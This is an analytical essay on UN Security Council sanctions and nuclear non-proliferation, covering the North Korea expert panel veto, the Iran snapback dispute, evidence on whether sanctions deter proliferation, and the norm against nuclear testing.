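The sanctions on North Korea have no end date, and the United States, Britain or France can veto any resolution to lift them. But the Panel of Experts needed a new resolution each year to continue, so a Russian or Chinese veto could end it. The Council had renewed the Panel's mandate unanimously for 14 years.

In the negotiations of early 2024, Russia proposed that the sanctions themselves also require yearly renewal. China supported this, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*, and the United States refused. Yearly renewal would have let Russia end every measure since 2006 with one veto. The American draft made some concessions. Malta's representative said it linked the renewal of the panel's mandate to wider discussion of the sanctions and made the panel's midterm report confidential. The Council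 postponed the vote by six days to allow more talks, but Russia vetoed the draft on 28 March. Thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained.

Russia argued that the sanctions had failed in their aims, had burdened the population and no longer reflected events, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee*. Russia also said that North Korea was the only country under sanctions without a time limit, and that the panel had become a Western tool that recycled headlines and poor-quality photographs. China also thought sanctions should not be indefinite, and said they had increased tension and harmed civilians without advancing disarmament.

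Some of Russia's criticism is fair. North Korea has kept building warheads, the sanctions slowed aid, and Western governments supplied much of the panel's information. But Russia exaggerated how unusual it was for the sanctions to have no end date, since the Council's sanctions on al-Qaeda have none either. The panel also had Russian and Chinese members, who could challenge its findings.

The American representative said Russia had vetoed the panel's renewal because the panel had begun to report on Russia's own violations. South Korea's ambassador compared the veto to "destroying a CCTV to avoid being caught red-handed". Shortly before the panel closed at the end of April, its investigators reported that debris from a missile that hit the Ukrainian city of Kharkiv came from a North Korean weapon. Russia might have wanted the sanctions eased in any case, but it had sought something like a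 time limit for several years while letting the panel continue. It probably acted when it did because the panel was now reporting on its own violations.

### The monitoring team outside the UN

In October 2024 eleven governments set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to continue the panel's work. They are Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The team combines these governments' own information with public information. According to the *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT)*, published by the British foreign ministry (FCDO), the team's first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia, and its second, that October, covered hacking and IT workers. A third, on workers abroad, followed in September 2026.

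North Korea's UN mission called the team illegal in January 2026 and said the international community could not recognise a body set up outside the UN, according to the Croatian site tportal. Russia's ambassador told the Council in April that the team had "no legitimate international authority" (Financial News, 2026). The charge of illegality is weak, because governments need no permission to share evidence and publish it. The complaint about authority is stronger, because the Council gave the panel its mandate and urged all states to cooperate with it, while no state has a comparable reason to answer the team's questions.

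China and Russia cannot hold back the team's reports, as China did with the panel's in 2011. But the team consists only of the United States and ten of its allies and close partners, so a government that doubts their motives can easily dismiss the findings. China and Russia, which host nearly all the North Korean workers abroad, do not take part. The members seem to recognise the problem, because they have repeatedly asked the Council to restore the panel with its former strength and structure.

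### North Korea at the Council in 2026

On 30 April 2026, two years after the panel closed, the Council held an open meeting on North Korea. Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Open Briefing* (2026) lists six members that requested it (Bahrain, Denmark, France, Latvia, the United Kingdom and the United States), along with Japan and South Korea. James Byrne of the Open Source Centre, a research group, showed how the group tracks ships by matching satellite images with the signals that vessels transmit. Between November 2025 and April 2026 it had identified at least five more ships involved in the banned trade in coal and other commodities.

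The American representative, Jennifer Locetta, said the cargoes of coal and iron went mainly to China. The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color reported that the United States had asked the 1718 Committee in December 2025 to put seven ships on its sanctions list, and that the committee had still not approved them. A listing can oblige states to turn a ship away from their ports. China and Russia had the most obvious reasons to delay these listings. The United States said it would also propose the newly identified ships for listing.

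The British representative, Archie Young, directly linked Russia's veto to what followed. In *Russia’s veto of the Panel of Experts was a calculated move*, he counted about 80 ballistic missile launches since March 2024 and said that North Korea had sent Russia more than 11,000 troops. The launches are a poor measure of the effect of the panel's closure, since North Korea had fired missiles at much the same rate while the panel was working. The loss of a common record of violations matters more, because governments now argue over whose findings to believe rather than how to respond to the panel's findings.

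Nebenzia told the meeting that the sanctions had become counterproductive and that the Council should review and relax them. In September Russia's deputy foreign minister, Andrei Rudenko, repeated the call and described the sanctions as open-ended and inhumane, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. A month later Russia's deputy UN ambassador told the General Assembly that Russia considered the question of denuclearisation closed, Sputnik reported. He blamed American and South Korean military exercises. Yet Russia had voted for every Council resolution ordering North Korea to disarm, and all of them are still in force.

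The eleven MSMT governments and the European Union replied on 28 October with a joint statement. They reaffirmed their commitment to complete, verifiable and irreversible denuclearisation, welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions, and urged all UN members, "particularly permanent members of the Security Council", to carry out the resolutions (The Korea Times' *S. Korea, US, partners reaffirm N. Korea denuclearization goal, back sanctions enforcement* (2026)). North Korea's foreign ministry called the statement a sign of "strategic failure" and said sanctions would not affect its position as a nuclear-armed state (The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026)).

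The two camps are somewhat closer than these statements suggest. In June Russia's foreign ministry welcomed an American decision to stop blocking exemptions for some aid projects in North Korea, according to RIA Novosti. In July South Korea stopped treating denuclearisation as its first priority and began work on a plan for mutual concessions if the North stopped enlarging its arsenal, although it still signed the October statement. Trump said in August that North Korea had responded well to an offer of talks. If talks begin, the United States may want some of the relief that China and Russia have been proposing, but any of the five permanent members could veto a formal change to the sanctions.

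The 1718 Committee can still agree on minor matters. On 13 November it amended its sanctions list entry for the Mansudae Overseas Project Group, a company listed since 2017 that sent North Korean workers abroad to build statues and monuments (Mr. Sanctions' *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Updates One Entry on Its Sanctions List* (2026)).

### Snapback and the sanctions on Iran

The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Council in 2006 for failing to cooperate with an investigation into undeclared nuclear work. Between 2006 and 2010 the Council adopted six resolutions on Iran, ordering it to suspend uranium enrichment, banning arms sales and freezing assets. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its programme in a deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU, known as the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA). The Council endorsed the deal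 in Resolution 2231 and lifted the sanctions on condition that they could be restored.

Western governments feared that Russia or China would veto new sanctions if Iran cheated, so the negotiators designed snapback to get around a veto. Once a participant in the deal notifies the Council of "significant non-performance", the Council has 30 days to adopt a resolution continuing the sanctions relief; if it does not, the old sanctions return automatically (UN News, 2025). One permanent member can therefore bring the sanctions back by vetoing that resolution, even if Russia and China object.

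The same voting rules have produced opposite results for sanctions and for monitoring, depending on what happens when the Council adopts nothing.

| Measure | If the Council adopts nothing | Who benefits from a veto |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions on North Korea | They continue | States that want the sanctions |
| Panel of Experts on North Korea | It closes | States that oppose monitoring |
| Relief for Iran, after a snapback notice | It ends after 30 days | States that want the sanctions |
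| Panel of Experts on Iran | It closes | States that oppose monitoring |

The United States left the JCPOA in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019 and later enriched uranium to 60%, close to the 90% that weapons designers prefer. In 2020 the first Trump administration tried to trigger snapback, but most of the Council, including Britain, France and Germany, said that a country that had left the deal could not use its procedures.

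Those three European governments were still in the deal, and on 28 August 2025 they gave notice themselves. They had offered to wait if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 19 September the Council voted on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. Four members supported it (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia), nine opposed it and two abstained. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the sanctions failed by the same vote. Neither draft came close to the nine votes it needed, so the Western vetoes made no difference. According to the governments that had called for them, the sanctions returned on the night of 27 September.

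### Why Russia and China deny that the sanctions returned

Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyanskiy, said before the deadline that there had been no snapback and would be none, TRT World reported. Russia and China argue that the European notice was invalid because the Europeans had not kept their side of the deal and had skipped its procedure for settling disputes. They also argue that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal was formally adopted, and that its expiry ended the Council's consideration of Iran's nuclear programme.

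Another paragraph of Resolution 2231 prevents the ten-year termination if the old resolutions have already come back into force. If the European notice was valid, the sanctions returned three weeks before the expiry date, so the expiry had no effect on them.

The argument about the notice is more serious. In its 1971 opinion on Namibia, the International Court of Justice said that a party that does not fulfil its own obligations cannot keep the rights it claims under the same relationship. After the United States left the deal, the Europeans gave Iran little of the trade it expected, and in 2023 they kept some restrictions that the deal required them to lift. They replied that Iran had broken the limits first and that they had used the dispute procedure in 2020. The wording of Resolution 2231 supports them, because it allows any participating state to give notice of what it "believes" to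 be significant non-performance, without requiring that state to have met its own obligations. The Western reading is probably better, but no court has ruled on it or is likely to.

The UN Secretariat has treated the sanctions as restored. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed members for a new Panel of Experts on Iran, but China and Russia rejected eight candidates in April 2026 (The National, 2026, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*). The 1737 Committee, which should oversee the sanctions, has no chair and cannot work. In September, China and Russia opposed a new attempt to revive it (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*).

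On 17 September the United States asked the Council to extend the panel's mandate for a year, although the panel had never had any members. Eleven members voted in favour, Pakistan and Somalia abstained, and Russia and China vetoed the draft. Nebenzia said it had no legal basis. Britain's ambassador, Sarah MacIntosh, said the sanctions remained "fully in force" and binding on every state. France said it would study how to enforce them. One option is a group like the MSMT, with France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States as members, according to NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* (2026).

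Companies and governments that trade with Iran must now choose between the two readings. A European bank will follow its government's reading, and would have had to consider American sanctions anyway. A Chinese refinery or a Russian arms exporter will also follow its own government's reading. So although the sanctions may legally apply to every country, in practice they mainly restrict trade by countries that already wanted them.

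### The strikes and the IAEA's referral

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and in the twelve-day war that followed Israel and the United States struck Iran's enrichment plants and other nuclear sites. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety. Iran's parliament responded by passing a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Mehr News reported that 221 of the 223 members present voted for it. A second war with Israel and the United States began on 28 February 2026, with more attacks on nuclear facilities. By mid-September it had reached a stalemate.

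Before the first strikes, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. This contained about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for about ten bombs by the IAEA's measure, though Iran would need to enrich the uranium further to make efficient weapons. Inspectors have been unable to verify its location since June 2025.

On 9 September 2026 the board voted to report Iran to the Security Council, for the first time in 20 years. Twenty-three members voted in favour, Russia, China and Niger voted against, and eight members abstained. The board had found Iran in non-compliance again in June, and on 1 September the agency had reported that Iran still refused to engage with it on access to certain sites. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that the strikes had made safe access to those sites "materially impossible", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to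 UN Security Council* (2026). President Masoud Pezeshkian later said that Iran would accept verification only as part of a diplomatic agreement.

The Council took up the referral on 27 October. Russia and China objected to holding the meeting, but a vote on the agenda is procedural, so they could not veto it. They lost by 11 votes to 2, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. They had lost by the same margin in March, when they tried to prevent a discussion of the 1737 Committee. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, told members that his inspectors had been ready to return for many months. Inspectors were carrying out checks only at the Bushehr power plant (News' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026)). The meeting produced no resolution.

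Nebenzia argued that the American and Israeli strikes had caused much of the verification problem, and that Iran had kept working with the IAEA and allowed inspections at undamaged sites, according to the Egyptian site El Balad. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said neither the Council nor the IAEA should still be examining Iran's case under Resolution 2231, and warned the United States that further attacks could be catastrophic, Iran's ABNA news agency reported. They have a point about the strikes, since a country cannot easily take inspectors into bombed tunnels during a war. But Grossi said Iran had also withheld access to, and information about, facilities that had not been attacked.

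Iran's ambassador, Amir Saeid Iravani, complained that the Council applied a double standard by staying silent about the attacks while criticising the country that had suffered them (NDTV's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Urges Iran To Grant Access*). His complaint has some historical basis. In 1981 the Council, with American support, condemned Israel's raid on Iraq's safeguarded reactor, but it has not condemned the strikes on Iran's safeguarded sites. The United States took part in those strikes and could veto any resolution condemning them.

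### What would happen if Iran gave notice

Iranian lawmakers have registered at least ten bills to leave the NPT. Hossein-Ali Haji Deligani submitted an urgent one on 20 September, arguing that after two rounds of attacks membership brought Iran only harm. Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, a member of parliament's national security committee, replied that Iran would stay in, on guidance from higher officials. He thought it should leave only once it had a nuclear weapon, because even talking about leaving had negative consequences, the Egyptian site Vetogate reported.

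The committee's chairman, Ebrahim Azizi, said on 23 November that parliament could pass a law quickly but that the decision belonged to the state's leadership (TASS's *Iran’s Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*). The government said it had received no such decision. Pezeshkian had ruled out leaving in September 2025, just before the sanctions returned. Iran's leaders may see the bills as most useful unpassed, because a threat to leave gives Iran something to trade in negotiations, whereas notice of withdrawal could give the United States or Israel a reason to attack again during the three months before it took effect.

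The Council promised in Resolution 1887 to "address without delay any State's notice of withdrawal from the NPT", including the events that the state gives as its reasons. It had done almost nothing when North Korea left the treaty in 2003. The resolution, adopted unanimously on 24 September 2009 at a meeting of national leaders chaired by President Obama, also affirmed that a state remains responsible after leaving for violations it committed as a member.

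In the same resolution, the Council encouraged suppliers to reserve the right to take back nuclear material and equipment if the buyer leaves or breaks its safeguards agreement. It also urged them to make sure that safeguards continue on whatever they have already supplied. Iran's main supplier is Russia, which built the Bushehr reactor and provides its fuel.

Resolution 1887 is a weak constraint. The Council did not invoke Chapter VII, and it promised only to address a withdrawal from the treaty, not to prevent or punish one. It also called on states outside the treaty to join as non-nuclear-weapon states, a call India had rejected in a letter before the vote. But Russia and China both voted for the resolution, so they would find it awkward to argue that a withdrawal was not a matter for the Council. They also could not veto a meeting if nine members wanted one, and discussing the withdrawal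 there would be enough to keep the Council's promise.

Russia and China would very probably veto new sanctions, so the Council's existing orders would become important. Iran's safeguards agreement lasts only while it belongs to the NPT, so leaving would end the inspectors' treaty right to enter. If snapback was valid, Iran would still have a duty under the UN Charter to suspend enrichment and cooperate with the IAEA, much as North Korea has had a Charter duty to disarm since 2006. If Russia and China are right that the old resolutions are no longer in force, an Iran outside the treaty would be in roughly India's position before 1998, with no binding Council decision against its nuclear programme.

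## Whether condemnation and sanctions deter other states

The Security Council has never made a state give up nuclear weapons it had already tested. Its responses could still help if they limited what that state could build or deterred other governments from doing the same. The table compares the cases and adds Iran, which is still in the NPT.

| State and date | Tested? | Treaty status | Protector among the permanent members | Council's response | Outcome |
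|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1960 | Yes | No treaty yet; joined in 1992 | Itself | None | Kept its weapons and tested until 1996 |
| China, 1964 | Yes | No treaty yet; joined in 1992 | Itself, from 1971 | None | Kept its weapons and tested until 1996 |
| India, 1974 | Yes | Never joined | Soviet Union | None | No further test for 24 years |
| South Africa, 1977 | Not openly | Joined in 1991 | France, the UK and the US, in part | Arms embargo | Built six bombs, then dismantled them |
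| Israel, 1981 | Not openly | Never joined | US | Call for safeguards | Kept its weapons |
| India, 1998 | Yes | Never joined | Russia, against sanctions | Condemnation and demands | Kept its weapons; no test since |
| Pakistan, 1998 | Yes | Never joined | China, against sanctions | Condemnation and demands | Kept its weapons; no test since |
| North Korea, from 2006 | Six times | Announced withdrawal in 2003 | China and Russia, in part | Ten sanctions resolutions | Still building weapons; no test since 2017 |
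| Iran, from 2006 | No | Member | Russia and China, in part | Sanctions, lifted under the 2015 deal and now in dispute | Enriched uranium to 60%; no known bomb |

There are too few cases to support strong conclusions. The Council has imposed sanctions only when no permanent member was prepared to veto them, so the sanctioned states also lacked a reliable protector, and the two effects cannot be separated. Simple comparisons can also mislead. India went 24 years without a test after the Council ignored its 1974 explosion, and it has gone 28 years without one since the Council condemned its 1998 tests, which, taken alone, would suggest that condemnation works only slightly better than silence.

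The table also leaves out the states that matter most for deterrence, those that considered building a bomb and decided against it because of the likely consequences. When deterrence works, there is no test, no Council meeting and often no public record. The nine cases are some evidence of how a punished state responds, but poor evidence of how punishment affects other governments.

### Coercing, constraining and signalling

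Researchers usually distinguish three aims of sanctions: changing the target's conduct, limiting its access to money and materials, and signalling that it has broken a norm. Other states may take the signal as a warning. Sanctions can fail at one aim and succeed at another. Those on North Korea did not end its weapons programme, though they may have slowed it for a time.

The Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a group of more than 50 scholars and practitioners, has tried to measure how often sanctions achieve each aim. According to the Graduate Institute in Geneva, the consortium's database covers every set of targeted sanctions the UN imposed between 1991 and 2014. The researchers split these 23 country regimes into 63 episodes to judge each change of policy separately. Biersteker and Bergeijk report that sanctions succeeded in coercing the target about 10% of the time, and in constraining it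 or signalling to it about 27% of the time.

Even the better figure, the consortium's 27%, means that sanctions failed in nearly three cases out of four. Most of the episodes also had nothing to do with nuclear weapons, since the Council uses sanctions mainly in civil wars and against terrorism. Biersteker and Bergeijk suggest that governments tempted to imitate a target may decide to comply when they see how sanctions stigmatise it. That is plausible, but the 27% is the share of cases in which sanctions sent a successful signal, which does not show whether they deterred other governments.

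*Sanctions for Nuclear Disarmament and Non-Proliferation* (Davenport, 2025), published by the Arms Control Association, reviews a 2025 book on nuclear sanctions edited by Armend Bekaj and Peter Wallensteen. One contributor, George Lopez, finds that very harsh sanctions on whole sectors such as banking and trade rarely succeed and more often harden the target's position. He also finds that sanctions are most likely to change a state's behaviour in the first two and a half years. North Korea fits this timing fairly well. Kim Jong Un made his offer in Hanoi 18 months after the Council's full ban on coal exports, and has made no comparable offer in public since.

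### How a government might weigh a test

An example with invented numbers shows how punishment might affect states that have not yet tested. Suppose three states would each gain 10 points in security and prestige from a nuclear test. Each would certainly be condemned, and would lose 1 point as a result. Their losses from sanctions would differ widely, because State A depends on trade and a powerful ally, State B is less exposed, and State C trades with hardly anyone.

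| | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from testing | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Cost of condemnation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cost of sanctions, if they come | 40 | 20 | 6 |
| Net gain if condemnation is the only response | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Net gain if there is also a 60% chance of sanctions | −15 | −3 | 5.4 |

If a state expects only condemnation, it tests, because it gains 10 points from testing and loses 1 from being condemned. If there is also a 60% chance of sanctions, each state's expected loss grows by 60% of the harm sanctions would do to it. That is 24 points for State A and 12 for State B, both more than the remaining gain of 9, so neither tests. For State C it is only 3.6 points, so it still tests.

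The Council then imposes sanctions on State C, which keeps its bomb because the bomb is worth 10 points to it and the sanctions take away only 6. A researcher who counted only imposed sanctions would find one case and no successes, although the threat had stopped two of the three states. This selection effect arises because a credible threat stops the vulnerable states early, so the sanctions we observe fall on the states least likely to give in.

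The threat's effect depends heavily on how likely governments think sanctions are. State B gives up testing only if it puts the chance above 45% (9 divided by 20), and State A only if it puts it above 22.5%. If a likely veto lowered their estimates to 30%, State B would test, and at 20% State A would too. The vetoes of 2022 and 2024 left the existing sanctions on North Korea in place, but they may have made other governments think new sanctions are less likely.

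The gain from testing can also change. If a rival's test raised it from 10 points to 30, even State A would come out ahead by testing, despite a 60% chance of sanctions. Pakistan was in roughly this position in May 1998, and its response is the closest thing in the record to a direct trial of whether punishing one state deters another. Pakistan had watched the United States impose sanctions on India and the Council deplore India's tests, but it still carried out its own tests 15 days after those sanctions began.

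The threat of sanctions also has to reach a government early. By the time a state is ready to test, it has already paid for the reactors, the enrichment plants and the scientists, so cancelling the test saves little. Sanctions should therefore be better at deterring states from starting weapons programmes than at deterring a test once the bomb is ready.

Changing a target's mind afterwards also requires it to believe that the sanctions would end if it complied. Miller (2019), writing for the Center for a New American Security, recommended making relief prompt and meaningful, with government export credits and clear rules on what business would be legal. He also suggested that governments put non-proliferation ahead of their other disputes with the target. A state that expects sanctions to continue over human rights or terrorism has less reason to give up its bomb.

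### Why few states have started weapons programmes since 1980

The political scientist Nicholas Miller made the main statistical case for the selection effect in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014). He combined an analysis of countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000 with a new data set of American non-proliferation sanctions and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. He argues that the threat of sanctions became credible in the late 1970s, when Congress wrote them into law and the United States began to use them regularly. Since then, he finds, sanctions have failed to halt programmes already under way, but states that depended on the United States have been less likely to start one. The governments that started one anyway were mostly isolated and had little to lose from sanctions.

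Nearly a dozen countries began nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple had done so since, according to *Nicholas Miller*, a Brown University profile from about 2014. At the earlier rate, about 19 more would have begun between 1980 and 2014, so the drop is too large to be chance. Governments became more cautious, but the reason is disputed.

Miller's doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), attributes most of the decline to the threat of sanctions. It also uses Pakistan and Taiwan to show that a threat can stop a programme in progress if the government depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of punishment. In the example above, State B would start a programme if it thought the chance of sanctions was 30%, and stop if it learned the chance was 60%.

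American officials made threats of this kind to South Korea in 1975 and 1976, when it planned to buy a French plant for separating plutonium. They warned that the purchase would endanger American loans for a power reactor and, eventually, the alliance. South Korea cancelled the purchase. The episode fits Miller's theory well, but most of the pressure was private, and the Security Council had no part in it.

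Inconsistent sanctions made American threats against Pakistan less credible. The United States cut off aid over Pakistan's enrichment programme in 1979, then restored the aid in 1981 because it needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. Davenport reports that the Pakistan chapter in Bekaj and Wallensteen's book calls American policy "erratic and dysfunctional" and concludes that threats of sanctions were credible only when there was international consensus.

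The effect of fearing sanctions is hard to separate from the effect of having an alliance. A state that depends on the United States has more to lose from American sanctions, but it often has American protection too, and so less need for a bomb. Under either explanation, dependent states would hold back. Miller's point about timing supports the sanctions explanation, because many of the alliances date from the 1950s and the fall in new programmes came later. But the Nuclear Suppliers Group also began work in the 1970s, making bomb technology harder to buy just as Congress was making sanctions automatic.

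It is also unclear whether Congress would act the same way today. A reviewer for ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, asked whether Congress's activism on non-proliferation could survive partisan polarisation, and cited Trump's exit from the Iran deal as a sign of how tempting it is to abandon a predecessor's commitments. If other governments expect American policy to change with each election, they should find both its threats and its promises of sanctions relief less credible.

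Joining the NPT might have made states more cautious. This is hard to measure because the states most willing to join may never have wanted a bomb. In a 2016 study, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this by using states' records on other treaties to estimate how willing each was to accept such commitments. After adjusting for that willingness, they found that members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The result suggests that joining had an effect, but it depends on how well a state's attitude to treaties in general reflects its attitude to the bomb.

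Fuhrmann and Lupu also summarized earlier statistical studies. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* draws on their summary to show that the results of 13 such studies vary widely, and it raises doubts about whether any statistical method could settle the question. Those doubts are reasonable because nearly every state belongs to the treaty, so researchers have few outsiders to compare with members, and those few are unusual. India, Israel and Pakistan all had serious military rivals and had decided long ago to keep the option of building nuclear weapons.

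None of these studies measures the effect of the Security Council. Most of the American threats that Miller studied came before 2006, when the Council first imposed sanctions over a nuclear test. No state is known to have started a new weapons programme since then, but new programmes were already rare. If states start two every 34 years, as they did after 1980 by the rough count above, twenty years without one would occur by chance about 30% of the time. The Council's sanctions may have deterred some states, but there are too few programmes to show whether they did.

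*Averting Catastrophe*, a law journal article, argues that the Council's reluctance to impose serious sanctions has weakened deterrence. It also blames the treaty's weak means of detecting violations, since a government that expects to escape notice has little reason to worry about the penalty. Deterrence against leaving the treaty is also weak. Germany has proposed requiring states that withdraw to use the nuclear material and technology they obtained as members only for peaceful purposes, and Luxembourg has proposed keeping their existing facilities under inspection. Ford, writing in the Fletcher Forum, nevertheless calls the global response to the question of deterring withdrawals "all but nonexistent".

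### Whether the prospect of sanctions deters South Koreans

South Korea resembles State A. It is a trading country allied with the United States, but it also has a nuclear-armed enemy, and most South Koreans say in polls that they want their country to have nuclear weapons. Researchers have asked whether they would still want them if acquiring them led to sanctions.

The best design is a randomised experiment, in which different people read different versions of the same scenario. Kyung Suk Lee ran one in December 2020 and reported it in *South Korean Cost Sensitivity and Support for Nuclear Weapons* (2024). One group read that a bomb would have no harmful consequences. Others read about economic damage from sanctions on the scale of South Korea's 1997 financial crisis, deaths from preventive strikes, or both.

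Other surveys asked people for their view on nuclear armament, then asked again after naming a cost. In a survey for the Asan Institute, a research centre in Seoul, Lee and Kang (2025, *Worth the Squeeze*) named sanctions but didn't say how severe they might be. According to The Asia Business Daily's *60% of Citizens Support Nuclear Armament*, the Korea Institute for National Unification (KINU) named six possible costs in 2023, including sanctions, the end of the American alliance and environmental damage. Researchers at Seoul National University told 1,785 people that sanctions would reduce their incomes, and varied how long they said the reduction would last, according to The Korea Daily's *Support for South Korea’s nuclear armament grows as confidence in U.S. waning*.

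| Survey | Support with no cost named | Support with costs |
|---|---|---|
| Kyung Suk Lee, 2020 | 73.4% | 48.3% with sanctions; 54.0% with strikes; 43.8% with both |
| KINU, 2023 | 60.2% | 36–37% with six costs |
| Seoul National University | – | 57.8% with six months of sanctions; 37% with permanent sanctions |
| Asan, 2025 | 76.2% | 68.1% with sanctions; 59.2% if American troops leave |

The prospect of sanctions reduces support for the bomb in every survey, and reduces it more when the threat is concrete. Unspecified "international sanctions" reduced support by only 8 points in the Asan poll, and by between 5 and 10 points in each of the three years before. When researchers described a loss that people could picture, support fell by 25 points. Russia wants time limits on the Council's sanctions, but if people in other countries think as these respondents do, sanctions that everyone expects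 to expire would deter them much less.

Possible consequences mattered less in a 2022 survey by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs. It described sanctions, Chinese pressure and the loss of American troops to South Koreans who supported a bomb, and only 11% of them changed their minds. Even in Lee's experiment, more than four people in ten still wanted a bomb if it meant an economic crisis and military strikes. Lee suggests that hostile foreign reactions may rally people behind their government and offset part of the damage.

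The public would not decide whether South Korea builds a bomb, and the people closer to that decision are more cautious. Perry World House's *Breaking Bad* describes a survey of the country's strategic elites in which only 34% favoured a bomb. The other 66% were opposed or unsure, mainly because they feared international condemnation, damage to the country's reputation and sanctions. This is some of the best evidence that condemnation matters in itself, at least to people who value their country's standing. But the survey measured only opinions, and officials might think differently if the American alliance were collapsing.

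The United States might not punish an ally for building nuclear weapons. Kim and Huffmon (2025), in *Costs of Extended Deterrence and US Public Support for South Korea’s Nuclearization*, ran experiments on American voters. Reading that protecting South Korea was becoming more expensive made voters more willing to see it build its own bomb, but did not change their views on responses such as cutting diplomatic and economic ties.

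Davenport lists Iran, Saudi Arabia, South Korea and Turkey as the current proliferation risks. The last three are American allies or partners, and the United States could veto any Council sanctions on them. A South Korean government that expected a veto would see almost no chance of facing UN sanctions. It would still have to worry about American law, Chinese retaliation and the loss of foreign uranium for its power reactors.

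### The norm against testing

Condemnation may also work slowly, by changing what governments regard as acceptable. In the example, each state lost 1 point from condemnation. If governments condemn every test, they may come to see testing as something respectable states do not do, and the next state to test will then lose more standing and cooperation. States may also refrain from testing out of habit, without calculating the consequences.

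The number of tests is consistent with this. Robert Floyd, the head of the test-ban organisation, has said that there have been more than 2,000 nuclear explosions since 1945, but fewer than 12 of them in the past three decades (The Korea Times). Only North Korea has openly tested since May 1998. Daryl Kimball's *The CTBT at 30* (Arms Control Association, 2026) calls the test-ban treaty (CTBT) one of the most successful agreements of the nuclear age, although it has never entered into force.

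The Council formally supported the norm against nuclear testing in Resolution 2310, which it adopted on 23 September 2016, two weeks after North Korea's fifth test. Fourteen members voted for the resolution and Egypt abstained. The Council did not invoke Chapter VII. It called on all states to refrain from nuclear explosions and urged the eight states then preventing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty from entering into force to ratify it without further delay. It praised national moratoria on testing but recognised that they lack the permanent and binding effect the treaty would have once in force. It also took note of a joint statement in which the five permanent members said that a test would defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

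The resolution had little visible effect. North Korea carried out its largest test less than a year after the vote. None of the eight countries has ratified the treaty since, and Russia has revoked its ratification, bringing the number of holdouts to nine. But the resolution covered all states, including the permanent members, which voted for it, whereas the Council's detailed demands in 1998 applied only to India and Pakistan.

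Two of those permanent members now talk about testing again. On 30 October 2025 President Trump ordered American tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. Some people took him to mean explosions, and others missile launches. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (2025), a podcast by Lewis and Stein, points out that he gave the order to the Department of War, whereas the Department of Energy is responsible for testing the weapons themselves. President Putin replied that Russia would test if the United States did, and ordered officials to prepare the site on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya in case, Kommersant reported.

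Neither country has openly tested since. In September 2026 Kimball said that the Trump administration had taken no active steps that year towards explosive tests, though he believed it was still exploring its options. Later that month the United States set off an underground chemical explosion in Nevada. The NNSA (2026), the American agency in charge of the nuclear stockpile, said the purpose was to improve the detection of small nuclear explosions. In November Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's envoy to the IAEA, urged nuclear states to keep strictly to their testing moratoria but said that it would be too optimistic to rule out new tests (Comănescu, 2026, *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global*).

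Four days after that interview appeared, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no date for it and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

Governments' statements about testing are evidence that the norm still has some influence. The United States accuses Russia and China of secret low-yield tests, and both deny it, though they could instead assert a right to test. Trump presented his order as a response to what others were doing, and Russia says it would only respond in kind. Each wants the other to be the first to break the moratorium. But self-interest could also explain this behaviour, because a government that benefits from the moratorium has good reason to blame its rivals for endangering it, whether or not it thinks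 testing is wrong.

The dispute over very small tests particularly endangers the norm because outsiders may be unable to tell who is right. The permanent members understand the treaty to ban any explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small, but nobody can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty enters into force. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the NNSA, suggested that the United States, Russia and China let one another bring radiation detectors to their subcritical experiments, which use nuclear material but stop short of a chain reaction. Kimball wants the five recognised nuclear powers to agree on voluntary measures of this kind.

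If the United States or Russia tested a nuclear weapon, it could veto even a Security Council resolution expressing regret. The norm against testing restrains the permanent members only as far as they choose to respect it or fear how other states would respond.

### Alliances, supply controls and simulation

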